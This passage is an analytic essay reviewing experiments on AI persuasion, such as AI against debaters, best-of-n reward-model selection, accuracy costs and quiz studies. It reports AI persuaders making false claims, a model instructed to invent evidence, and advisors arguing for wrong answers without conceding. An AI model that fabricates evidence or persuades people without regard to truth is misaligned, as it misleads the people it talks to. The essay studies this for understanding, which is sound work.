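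The slowed AI tied with the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The AI at full speed was 4.2 points more persuasive than the slowed version.

This result helps explain the earlier ones. Anthropic gave models and people the same word limit, and GPT-4 without personal data wrote less than its human opponents. Neither experiment found a significant difference between AI and human persuaders. In the 2026 contest, the AI had no length limit at first, and it won easily until the researchers restricted how much it could write.

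But throughput doesn't explain all of AI's lead over ordinary people. The slowed AI was about as persuasive as the coached debaters, who moved people by 9.7 points, while laypeople moved them by only 4.7. This comparison is rough because it crosses two experiments, but it suggests that AI would still beat most people by several points at human speed. Because throughput does matter, Ana's lawyer is at less of a disadvantage in a letter than he would be in a chat, since he can spend a week on the letter and make it as long as he wants.

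The experiment can't separate the effects of length and speed, because the slowed AI's replies differed in both. Waiting a minute and a half for each reply is tedious, and participants enjoyed those conversations less, but they stayed for just as many turns. The largest drops were in how strong they found the arguments and how much they felt they had learned, which each fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale, roughly twice as much as enjoyment or feeling understood.

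### Why more claims persuade

Slowing the AI cut its fact-checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the 13 human and AI conditions in the first two experiments, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Hackenburg and colleagues propose a "claim-density" account, in which AI is more persuasive than humans because it can fit more claims into a conversation.

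The AI made more claims than the coached debaters mainly because it wrote about seven times as much. At full speed, it wrote about 1,900 words in an average conversation, with roughly two claims per hundred words. The debaters made about four or five claims in fewer than 300 words, or slightly under two per hundred.

The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, though. The slowed AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive. When the team included the slowed AI in their analysis, human persuaders were an estimated 1.4 points more persuasive than AI at the same number of claims, although this fell just short of statistical significance. Each of the debaters' claims seems to have been more persuasive, perhaps because they chose claims better or tied them more closely to what the other person had said.

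Thirteen averages can't establish a cause, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open why more claims would persuade. Each claim might persuade people a little more. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. Or people might take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, without weighing each one.

By the mechanism test, the difference in these experiments is one of degree. On any of these explanations, AI persuades by a means that people also use, because the number of claims also predicted which human groups were more persuasive. The AI didn't sound more certain than the human persuaders, and it used fewer words such as "completely" and "always". In 71% of their conversations, the humans reported relying more on stories, shared values or careful listening than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive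 than the rest.

The third explanation could still be a problem for Ana's rule. The number of facts a lawyer produces is a reasonable clue to the strength of his case, because finding each one takes effort. An AI system can produce 37 facts for either side, so the number mostly reflects how fast it writes. People can also exploit a listener who counts facts. In the "Gish gallop", named after the creationist Duane Gish, a speaker makes more claims than an opponent has time to answer. A listener who knows about the tactic can stop counting claims and ask about the two or three that matter most.

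Reading speed also limits how much the AI can say. At 240 words a minute, 1,900 words take about eight minutes to read, more than half of a typical conversation. The AI could perhaps double its output before its partner had no time left to reply. Cutting its claims to a third reduced its effect by 4.2 points, so if each doubling adds the same amount, twice as many claims would add about 2.6 points.

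### Persuasion by true and false facts

Tom Stafford, a psychologist at the University of Sheffield, calls persuasion by facts "good news for human reasonableness, not bad" in a comment quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026). The argument is that if persuasion requires evidence, what anyone can be persuaded of ultimately depends on what people can reasonably claim about reality, so a persuader with a bad case will find fewer facts to support it.

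The experiments undermine the idea that persuading people with factual claims requires the claims to be true. Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot, and about as strongly associated with persuasion. Counting only the accurate claims predicted persuasive effect less well than counting all of them. Persuasion therefore seems to have required statements that *sounded* like evidence, which are much easier to find than real evidence.

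Suppose the AI tells Ana that 214 lorries a day use the High Street and that a similar bypass halved accidents in another town. If both claims are true, she learns something. If the AI invented the second, she is just as impressed but believes something false. Even if both are true, they may be the only two facts out of thirty that support the bypass, which is the problem with Yudkowsky's coin.

In a commentary on earlier experiments, Stafford considers an arms race in which each side finds or invents facts for its models to use, and compares it with the invention of books. People have been able to fill books with lies for thousands of years, but books still persuade because they often contain facts and arguments. Stafford argues that people will come to trust models less if the models lie too often, and that fact-checkers, the media and conversations with other people also help to expose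 falsehoods.

That is plausible over years, but it depends on people finding out that a model misled them. Ana can't find out during the conversation, and without feedback she has no reason to trust the next one less. Stafford's optimism therefore depends mostly on the setting, which also gives Ana much of her protection from the lawyer.

The accuracy findings fit the overgeneralization objection well. The analysis covered both human and AI persuaders, and participants weren't good at catching inaccuracies from either. Some AI models were more accurate on average than the human groups, while others were far less accurate. A voter who talks to an accurate model instead of a careless canvasser could end up better informed, even though both are trying to persuade her. But these experiments don't show whether AI leads people to false conclusions more often than human advocates do.

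### Giving money away

The fourth experiment tested whether persuasion could lead people to give up money, rather than only change a rating on a scale. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, which had raised £824,297 for the same charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

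Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised 6.6 pence more per person and the AI raised 21.3 pence more. The difference was 14.7 percentage points of the bonus (confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1). The AI persuaded more people to donate than the canvassers did, and the donors it persuaded gave more.

The team had good reason to test this separately, because earlier work had found that conversations full of information, which are very effective at changing attitudes, are less effective at getting people to take political action. Here the AI used a narrower kind of information and still outperformed the canvassers. Participants also rated it higher on all seven fundraising techniques the team asked about. The largest differences were in helping people plan how to act and in building up from small commitments, although the team had instructed it to use neither. Hackenburg and colleagues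 caution that people who have just given money may rate everything about the conversation more highly.

All seven techniques are familiar to human fundraisers, so on the mechanism test this again looks like a difference in degree. But the experiment didn't include a slowed AI, so we don't know whether volume explains the lead as it did for attitudes. The sums were also tiny, and persuading people to donate some of a pound they have just been given is different from persuading them to give £36.50, the average amount AppcoUK's donors gave.

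### Five to ten months later

In September 2026, the team invited everyone to answer the questions again. In the three experiments on attitudes, 2,782 people did so, most of them about ten months after their conversation.

| | Immediately (pp) | 5–10 months later (pp) | 95% confidence interval (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |

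AI was still 1.5 points ahead, but its effect had shrunk by about six sevenths. The human effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what participants did with a new £1 bonus four and a half months later. The team had not registered the follow-up in advance.

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that inattention or a wish to please the researchers can't easily explain effects that last for months. That is a good reason to think the remaining 1.9 points are real, but it applies less to the 11 points that disappeared. Some of that lost effect may have been real changes of mind that wore off, and some may have been participants only being polite.

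At the follow-up, about 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with about 5% of the human persuaders' effect, though the human figure is very uncertain. This counts against the suspicion that the AI persuaded people because its long, fast messages left them little time to think of objections. Attitudes that people adopt without much thought tend to fade sooner, so if that were so, the AI's effect should have faded faster than the human effect.

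A conversation the evening before the vote could shift Ana by 13 points, while one the previous spring would hardly matter unless the company kept talking to her. Nobody knows yet whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up.

### Whether any human could match the AI

Averages can hide a few unusually persuasive people, so the team also estimated the effect of each human persuader in the first two experiments. This gave 318 estimates, including two for each coached debater, one before coaching and one after. The highest, 9.9 points for a coached debater, was below the AI's average of 13.9.

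Each estimate is based on few conversations, about eight for a typical layperson and 18 for a debater before coaching. The method therefore pulls uncertain estimates towards the group's average, which can hide people who are exceptional as well as those who were lucky. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 people were significantly above the AI. About 16 would have been by chance if every human had been exactly as good as the AI.

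The debaters differed too little for the analysis to detect any spread among them, so the team used a standard deviation of 0.7 points, based on all the human groups. If scores follow a bell curve even at the extremes, the best of a million such debaters would be about 3.4 points better than the average one, whereas the AI led the debaters by 6.0 points.

That calculation describes people working alone, but the range test allows them help. The experiment withheld the help that would probably have mattered most. The team disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, and human persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. If the construction company gave its lawyer two researchers, a fast typist and a folder of ready-made paragraphs on every objection to the bypass, he could send Ana 300 relevant words within seconds. Since slowing the AI was enough to produce a tie, speeding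 up the human might do the same. A campaign couldn't afford such a team for every voter, which is a difference in cost.

There may also be better human persuaders than the ones who took part. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) distinguishes typical professionals from the human peak, such as Bill Clinton in face-to-face political conversation, and places superhuman persuasion at a further level. World-champion debaters are at the peak of debating, but they train to win over judges with speeches. Hardly anyone has spent a career persuading strangers in 15-minute text chats, so it is hard to say where the human peak for that task lies. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better.

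AI has outperformed every individual who has faced it in this contest, including some of the world's most skilled debaters. It has not passed the range test, because to do so it would also have to beat a well-equipped human team.

### Other settings and other kinds of AI

A typed chat suits a language model. In speech, nobody can take in 1,900 words in eight minutes while also replying, so much of the AI's extra volume would be useless. A human persuader could also use tone of voice and eye contact. However, some evidence suggests that moving away from text might not help human persuaders much. Hackenburg and colleagues cite studies in which political video was only slightly more persuasive than text, and in which skilled listening did not make a video conversation more persuasive.

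The persuaders and participants were also strangers. If Ana's sister thinks the bypass is a bad idea, Ana knows how often her sister is right about such things, so an AI that persuades Ana better than an unfamiliar canvasser may not persuade her better than her sister does. The participants were online volunteers, paid about £12 an hour, and unlike most voters they had agreed to spend time in a conversation. Stafford doubts that people surrounded by persuasive text would give each piece of it 14 minutes of attention. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts that AI is ahead in such experiments but finds no evidence of a comparable effect outside them.

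During the conversation, the AI beat the debaters mainly by writing more, with little or none of the search and filtering that are supposed to set AI persuaders apart. For the reply to the overgeneralization objection, this may matter as much as what the AI did do. It answered within a second, which left little time to write two thousand drafts and score them against a model of the participant. However, the researchers had already chosen its strategy based on an earlier experiment, and its developers' training may have favored answers that sound convincing.

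## Experiments that increase the optimization

If searching and filtering make AI a powerful persuader, an AI that compares more replies, or knows more about its listener, should persuade people much better than the same AI without those advantages. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) varied both advantages in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, the experiment with 19 language models that Simon describes. The later contest with the debaters varied neither, but its AI persuaders used the strategy that had worked best in the earlier experiment.

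As in that contest, participants in the UK rated a political position before and after a text conversation, which lasted about nine minutes on average. The researchers balanced the 707 positions between left and right, so the AI systems, like lawyers, often argued for conclusions that couldn't all be correct. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 42,357 people gave 76,977 sets of answers, and some took part more than once.

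### Choosing among twelve replies

The researchers built a reward model to predict which reply would persuade a participant most, then let it choose what the AI said:

1. They took 56,283 conversations from their first study, in which they had measured how far each participant's opinion moved.
2. They cut each conversation off after every turn. A seven-turn conversation gave them seven examples, containing the first turn, the first two turns, and so on.
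3. They trained a copy of GPT-4o to predict, from each fragment, how much the whole conversation would persuade the participant. It also had to predict the participant's next message, whether they had given the latest reply a thumbs up, and how they would rate the conversation. These extra tasks helped keep it from fitting quirks of the training data.
4. In the next two studies, a second model wrote 12 or 20 possible replies each time a participant sent a message. The reward model scored them all, and the participant saw only the winner.

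This is the same best-of-n selection that the construction company used for Ana's letter, with far fewer candidates but a new choice at every turn.

| Model writing the replies | Candidates per turn | Effect without selection (pp) | Effect with selection (pp) | Gain (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 12 | 5.72 | 8.57 | +2.85 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 12 | 7.42 | 9.45 | +2.03 |
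| GPT-3.5 | 12 | 8.06 | 7.84 | −0.22 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 12 | 8.38 | 8.11 | −0.27 |
| GPT-4.5 | 12 | 10.98 | 10.75 | −0.23 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 20 | 8.37 | 8.67 | +0.30 |
| Grok-3 | 20 | 8.73 | 9.17 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4.5 | 20 | 10.08 | 11.26 | +1.18 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 20 | 11.42 | 12.31 | +0.89 |

These figures are slightly lower than the study's main estimates because participants who left before the final questions are counted as unpersuaded. In the main estimates, selection added 2.32 points for the two Llama models, about a third of their original effect. For the commercial models, it added 0.63 points on average, or about 6%.

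Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that selection helped the commercial models less because their replies to a given message are more alike. That fits how best-of-n selection works, since the gain is proportional to how much the candidates vary. The difference between 12 and 20 candidates matters much less, because the best of 20 is on average only about 15% further above the mean than the best of 12.

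Selection made the smaller Llama model as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o. The researchers conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems this way. But a copy of GPT-4o trained on tens of thousands of conversations with real people chose the small model's replies, so a campaign with a laptop and no such data could not repeat the result.

Selection by the reward model added 1.15 fact-checkable claims per conversation for the Llama models. Across the study's different instructions, each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion, so the added claims would explain only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points. The reward model therefore selected for more than the number of facts, perhaps for more relevant claims or a better tone. This makes the mechanism test harder to apply here than in the contest with the debaters, where the number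 of claims seemed to explain most of the AI's lead.

### From twelve candidates to millions

If the persuasive effects of replies follow a bell curve, the best of a million candidates is about three times as far above average as the best of 12. With a million candidates, the Llama models' gain of 2.3 points would grow to about 7, and the gain of 0.8 points that commercial models got from 20 candidates would grow to about 2. An AI that moves people by 12 points instead of 10 would still differ only in degree.

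The worry about large searches, however, is that the curve has a long tail, and the experiment can rule out only some long tails. Suppose one reply in a thousand contained a trick that moved people by an extra 30 points. With 20 candidates in each of seven turns, 13% of conversations would have at least one such reply among the candidates. If the reward model always recognized the trick, the average effect would rise by about 4 points, five times the gain that the commercial models showed. So a trick that common and that strong probably doesn't exist among the replies these models normally write, unless the reward model can't recognize it. The experiment couldn't have detected a trick that turned up once in a hundred million replies.

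The reward model probably couldn't have identified anything so rare, because the roughly 400,000 replies it was trained on almost certainly included no examples. Its scores for ordinary replies were also imperfect, since people's ratings change for many reasons besides what the AI has just said. Halving the correlation between the scores and the real effects halves the gain from the same search. The small gains may therefore reflect a weak reward model rather than resistant listeners.

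The candidates also had less variety than a real campaign would want. The researchers randomly assigned each conversation one strategy, such as storytelling or citing evidence, and all the candidates in that conversation followed it. This is like the company asking Ana's lawyer for 12 letters about the bypass and requiring every one to tell a story about a child crossing the road. Hackenburg and colleagues chose this design to separate the effect of selection from the effect of strategy, and they expect that choosing among candidates with different strategies would work better.

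### Larger models, new training and personal data

Other changes made more difference than selection did for the best models. Across all the models, a tenfold increase in the computation used for initial training was associated with a gain of 1.59 points. Among open models that the researchers had given identical further training, the gain was 1.83 points. Commercial models, which had all received different further training, showed no reliable trend.

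The clearest sign that further training matters comes from comparing two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers believe are the same size. The March 2025 version was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, a larger gain than the 3.19 points the study's trend predicts from a hundredfold increase in scale. OpenAI hasn't published enough detail for outsiders to say what caused the change. The newer model may have been better at finding relevant facts, or OpenAI may have trained it towards answers that people find appealing, which would be a form of selection.

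Instructions mattered too. Telling a model to lead with facts and evidence moved people by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Connecting the issue to the listener's moral values did worse than the plain instruction, as did drawing out the listener's own views before arguing, though human campaigners value both strategies.

Personal data helped least. Hackenburg and colleagues tried putting it in the AI's instructions, using it in training, and giving it to the reward model. The data included the participant's initial rating and their explanation of it and, with some methods, details such as age, gender, education, party and trust in AI. On average, personal data added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than 1 point.

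That result counts against only one version of the reply's point about audience models. The reward model is a model of an audience, British survey participants in general, and filtering with it clearly helped the Llama models. Adding facts about the individual did little. We should expect this if the same arguments work best on nearly everyone, as Coppock, Hill and Vavreck's results on political advertising also suggest. If so, an AI system that writes a different letter to each household may gain more from neighbors being unable to compare their letters than from fitting each letter to its reader.

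The 0.43 points measure only what the questionnaire added, because even without it the AI could learn about participants from what they wrote in the chat. The test also didn't cover an AI that knows far more about someone than their age and party, such as a companion chatbot with a year of their private messages.

### Newer systems, with real and simulated readers

Work from 2026 doesn't show larger gains from optimization in real people. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), 835 Americans read short texts on ten political issues. One group read texts by a small open model trained on conspiracy websites. Another read texts by the same model after further training on persuasive arguments, and these changed opinions by 0.30 standard deviations more. For a third group, the researchers also trained the model on pairs of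 arguments to prefer the one that had changed earlier readers' opinions more. This is closer to direct optimization for persuasion, but it added only 0.03 standard deviations.

With about 175 readers in each group, the true benefit of that last stage could plausibly be anywhere from −0.18 to 0.24. The pairs also came from the same collection of arguments as the previous stage, so the model may have had little left to learn from them. Hackenburg and colleagues found the reverse order of results. Training the Llama models to imitate 9,270 especially persuasive conversations added only 0.26 points, which could be chance, while selection by effect worked. Oddly, too, GPT-4's texts moved Dalmiere and colleagues' readers no more than neutral texts did, whereas a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved readers in the British experiment by about 6 points. Dalmiere and colleagues' study wasn't preregistered,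 and its results are too uncertain to show which kind of training matters.

*ARGUS* (Hu, 2026) describes a system much closer to the one Wei Dai imagined. The system first lists the positions a likely opponent holds, the beliefs and motives behind them, and the values the argument must accommodate. It then plans which parts of the argument should rely on logic, emotion, authority or evidence, searches the web for support, writes a draft and revises the weakest aspects.

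The results come from simulated readers. A language model, GPT-5.4, compared ARGUS's arguments with those of four simpler systems. On short debate topics, with GPT-5-mini doing the writing, ARGUS won 82.5% of its comparisons, while a system that only planned before writing won 22.5%. When the same judge scored each argument separately for persuasiveness on a five-point scale, ARGUS got 4.19 and the planning system got 4.21. Hu also reports that ARGUS did well at changing the positions of language models playing resistant readers.

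None of this shows how Ana would react. ARGUS uses a language model to judge and improve its own drafts, so it may be learning what language models rate highly. Anthropic's models, at least in 2024, were poor at predicting which arguments would persuade people. ARGUS also models a typical opponent of a position instead of a particular reader. These comparisons don't separate the effect of that audience model from the effects of planning, research and revision.

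### The cost in accuracy

Selecting replies for persuasion reduced the Llama models' share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. The commercial models showed no significant loss of accuracy, but they also gained little persuasiveness. To check so many claims, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o with web search, whose ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers (correlation 0.84).

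The changes that made models much more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. The share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o than for the August 2024 version. When the researchers told the March version to rely on facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

To see what a determined persuader could achieve, Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to predict which 500 conversations would be most persuasive, based on the AI model, its training, its instructions and its use of personal data. These conversations moved people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average.

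| | Average conversation | 500 most persuasive (predicted) |
|---|---|---|
| Effect (pp) | 9.4 | 15.9 |
| Effect on people who initially disagreed (pp) | 15.2 | 26.1 |
| Fact-checkable claims | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Claims rated inaccurate | 16.0% | 30.0% |

Someone in one of these conversations read roughly seven inaccurate claims instead of one. They also read roughly 16 accurate claims instead of five, so it isn't obvious that they ended up worse informed.

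The evidence suggests that the false claims were a by-product of producing so many facts, not the cause of the extra persuasion. An AI that has to produce 22 facts in nine minutes will get more of them wrong. The false claims could still have made the AI more persuasive, since an invented statistic can be more striking than a real one. But when the researchers told the larger Llama model to make up evidence whenever that would be more persuasive, its persuasive effect didn't rise. The estimate was 0.73 points lower than when they told it to use real information, a difference that could be chance. This was a weak test, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

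The rest of the data are consistent with this. Among conditions with equal numbers of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were never significantly more persuasive, and in two of the four sets of conversations they were significantly less persuasive. Training the Llama models to imitate persuasive conversations raised the share of their claims that were accurate by 4.9 percentage points, without making the models less persuasive.

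If inaccuracy is a by-product, a developer could in principle make a persuasive AI more truthful without making it less persuasive. But the selection itself doesn't reward accuracy. The reward model learned only from participants' reactions, and participants in the later contest could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, so a false claim that sounds as good as a true one will score as well. This supports the premise that selection for persuasive power favours true claims only as far as the audience can recognise them.

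### Opinions and signatures

A reward model improves only what its training data measure, and in this experiment they measured opinions. The construction company may care more about whether Ana signs its petition. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 14,779 British adults that tested whether the same methods work for actions. An AI talked with each participant about one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants could then sign the petition on a separate website by entering their name and email address and agreeing to receive updates from the organization.

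Conversations of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most weren't the ones that gathered the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing was 0.05. Participants' reports of how much they had learned correlated strongly with the change in their opinions (0.87) but not with their willingness to sign (−0.15).

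Fifteen combinations are too few to rule out a relationship, since the data are compatible with a true correlation of 0.5. The second experiment gives better evidence because it compares strategies directly. Leading with facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it raised signing by 16.2 points, the smallest increase of the eight strategies. Helping people plan when and how to act raised it by 21.2 points, and building up from small commitments raised it by 20.6. An AI that could choose among all the strategies did best, at 23.7 points.

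Hackenburg and colleagues explain this with the familiar distinction between persuading and mobilizing. The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, and increased signing mainly among people who did. If Ana already wants the bypass, twenty more facts about road safety won't change her view, but a reminder that signing takes two minutes might get her to sign.

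So optimizing an AI for persuasion doesn't make it better at every kind of influence. To get more signatures, a company would need a separate reward model trained on records of who signed. Even then it might gain little, because the best and worst strategies differed by only 7.5 points. The result matters for the debunking argument because it means an AI can succeed without making its conclusion seem any truer. If a supporter signs because the AI helped her plan the next step, the AI hasn't given her a bad argument and may not have given her any argument.

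### Whether persuadability has a ceiling

One ceiling comes from the measurement scale, since someone who already agrees at 95 out of 100 can move up by at most 5 points. This may partly explain why, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the AI's lead over humans was 8.7 points among people who were initially fairly opposed but only 3.7 among those who were fairly favorable. It can't explain why the average effect isn't larger, though, because people who disagree have plenty of room to move.

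There may also be a psychological ceiling, as McKenna suggests, but the experiments neither confirm nor exclude one. In the British data, persuasiveness kept rising with the logarithm of model scale, and a curve that could level off didn't predict the results significantly better than a straight line. Even if the straight line holds, progress through scale alone would be slow. A leading model in the study moved people by 10.6 points, and doubling that would take nearly seven tenfold increases in computation.

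Adding more claims may bring diminishing returns as well. In the contest with the debaters, the AI made about 25 more claims per conversation at full speed than when the researchers slowed it down. At 0.30 points each, those claims should have added 7.5 points, but the full-speed AI was only 4.2 points more persuasive. This is only weak evidence, because the comparison combines results from two experiments that used different models and issues.

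Lasting change may have a lower limit than immediate change. Right after the British experiment, people who had talked with GPT-4o had moved by 8.8 points, and people who had read a single message from it had moved by about 6. A month later the effects were 3.2 and 3.0, so conversation had lost almost all of its advantage. The advantage from selection could fade in the same way, since the reward model was trained to predict opinions at the end of the conversation, not a month later.

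A ceiling would limit the damage an AI persuader could do, but it wouldn't make Ana's rule for dealing with advocates work. If an AI system can move her by the same 15 points whichever side it argues for, she can't tell from the size of the shift whether the bypass is safe.

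## Experiments where the right answer is known

To apply the evidential test, researchers need questions with known answers, such as quiz questions. They can then have persuaders argue for right answers and wrong ones, and compare how often they succeed in each case.

### Arguing for right and wrong answers

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, had 888 people take a quiz of ten two-choice questions about trivia, illusions and future events. Some chatted with one of 354 human persuaders, others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 180 worked alone. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer they had argued for. Quiz takers with a persuader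 knew that it might be a person or an AI and that its advice might not help.

A follow-up study replaced Claude with DeepSeek v3 but included no human persuaders, so Liu and colleagues compared DeepSeek with the human persuaders from the first study on the trivia and illusion questions that both studies used.

| Persuader | Success, right answer | Success, wrong answer | Gap (pp) | Likelihood ratio | Quiz accuracy, right answer | Quiz accuracy, wrong answer |
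|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid humans | 85.1% | 35.4% | 49.8 | 2.4 | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% | 42.9 | 1.9 | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid humans, shared questions | 89.8% | 28.2% | 61.5 | 3.2 | 85.4% | 68.5% |
| DeepSeek v3, shared questions | 91.9% | 34.7% | 57.2 | 2.6 | 83.6% | 57.8% |

A persuader succeeded if the quiz taker chose the answer the persuader was arguing for. People who worked alone answered 70.2% of the questions correctly in the first study and 75.3% in the follow-up. DeepSeek's accuracy figures also include questions about finance and conspiracy theories.

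All the persuaders succeeded far more often when arguing for right answers, so agreeing with any of them was evidence that the answer was right, though somewhat weaker evidence when the persuader was an AI. Starting from even odds, a quiz taker who agreed with a human should have been 71% confident in the answer, and one who agreed with Claude 66%. By the evidential test, this is a fairly small difference in degree.

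The ratios are also less precise than they look. When a persuader argues for the right answer and there are only two options, following the persuader means answering correctly, so the success and accuracy figures should match. They differ by several points. Ratios calculated from accuracy are closer together, at 2.1 for humans and 1.8 for Claude.

A bigger problem is that quiz takers often knew the answer already. A persuader who wrote nothing would have been counted as succeeding with 70.2% of right answers and 29.8% of wrong ones, which also gives a ratio of 2.4. Comparing quiz takers who had a partner with those who worked alone gives a better estimate of the effect of persuasion. If persuaders changed answers only in the direction they argued for, Claude corrected about 41% of the answers that would have been wrong and changed about 22% of those that would have been right to wrong ones.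 For humans, the figures were 26% and 11%. The ratios are again 1.9 for Claude and 2.4 for humans, but the uncertainty is large enough that the true ratios could be equal.

Claude may have been more persuasive than humans in general, rather than especially good at deception. Its lead over them was 3.5 points for right answers and 10.3 for wrong ones, but Liu and colleagues point out that people who already get 70% right have little room to improve. Measured in odds, which allow for this, Claude's advantage was about 1.4 to 1 for right answers and 1.5 to 1 for wrong ones.

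Greater general persuasiveness alone can lower the likelihood ratio. Suppose, as before, that Ana's lawyer convinces her 60% of the time when he is right and 30% when he is wrong, a ratio of 2. A rival who doubles the odds of success in both cases convinces her 75% of the time when right and 46% when wrong, and the ratio drops to 1.6. Ana learns less from agreeing with the rival because he convinces her so often, even though he doesn't favour falsehood.

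The human persuaders weren't a very demanding comparison, despite the money. They wrote about 14 words per question, while Claude wrote about 70. Claude also used more words such as "completely" and "definitely", which were associated with greater success. In the later contest with elite debaters, the AI used fewer such words than its human rivals and still won, so a confident style can't be the general explanation for AI's success.

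Claude's lead was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about a point with each later one, almost entirely because quiz takers became harder to mislead. Quiz takers who stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it followed Claude 60.5% of the time afterwards, down from 72.6% before. Human persuaders saw no such drop. These analyses were exploratory, but they suggest that people discount an AI persuader once they have caught it arguing for a wrong answer.

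### Advisors who are always wrong

Feedback makes it easier to notice when an advisor is wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, a study from November 2026, tested how much feedback matters. Participants answered 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with an advisor. In the first three experiments, the advisor was an AI, GPT-4.5. Over the first four conversations, it built up a record of always being right with some participants and always being wrong with others. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer.

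| Final question | Feedback after each conversation | Success after being right four times | Success after being wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Participant unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Participant confident and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Participant confident and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, people trusted the bad advisor less, though it still changed most people's minds when they were unsure. Without feedback, its record made no detectable difference. (The gap between 38% and 48% could be chance.)

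The participants without feedback could sometimes tell when the AI was wrong. In the first four conversations of the experiment with confident participants, the AI persuaded 81% of those it disagreed with when it was right and only 48% when it was wrong. But people who rejected its false claims didn't trust it less afterward, whereas Liu and colleagues' quiz takers did, perhaps because they were paid for correct answers. Ana's position is closer to that of the participants without feedback, since she won't see accident figures for the bypass until years after the vote.

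The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisors, who were other participants. Everyone got feedback, and advisors had been right in either all or half of the earlier conversations. In the final conversation, the human advisors changed people's minds 65% of the time when arguing for a true answer and 33% when arguing for a false one. GPT-5 changed people's minds 78% of the time for true answers and 63% for false ones. The likelihood ratios are 2.0 for the human advisors and 1.2 for GPT-5, which happen to be close to the invented ratios for Ana's two letters.

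With only 263 final conversations, the difference between the human gap of 32 points and the AI gap of 15 was not statistically significant. The AI gap also fell just short of significance. GPT-5's truth advantage could therefore be as large as the human one, or its true ratio could be close to 1, in which case its success would be no evidence of the truth.

Some of the human truth advantage seems to come from the advisors. When they argued against their own original answer, they succeeded 74% of the time with true claims and 26% with false ones. When they argued for it, the figures were 56% and 43%. People seem to find it hard to defend something they think is false, though a lawyer with years of practice may find it easier. Advisors also sometimes conceded, which is a strong clue for the listener. Across the four experiments, the AI advisors conceded in 8% of the conversations where they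 had to defend a false answer. All of those concessions came from GPT-4.5, and GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations. The human advisors conceded in 6% of all their conversations.

How much an AI's success showed about whether it was right also depended on the listener's confidence. Across all four experiments, an AI arguing with someone who was 50% confident had an estimated 83% chance of success when it was right and 82% when it was wrong, so its success was almost no evidence that it was right. For someone who was 90% confident, the estimates were 77% and 60%, making success about 1.3 times as likely when the AI was right. People who enjoyed effortful thinking were harder to persuade, but people who rated themselves as experts in a subject were not.

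People mostly ask for advice when they are unsure, and in that situation the AI failed the evidential test because it persuaded people of false answers as often as true ones. Human advocates may fail it too. The comparison with human advisors used questions that people felt confident about, so we don't know whether humans would have done any better with people who were unsure.

### Two persuaders instead of one

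The persuaders in those two studies had no opponent. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) compared a lone AI persuader with two opposed ones. Judges answered questions about science fiction stories that only the persuaders could read. In a debate, two AI systems defended different answers over three rounds. In a "consultancy", the judge could question a single system, which defended an answer that was equally likely to be right or wrong. A software tool marked quotations that really came from the story.

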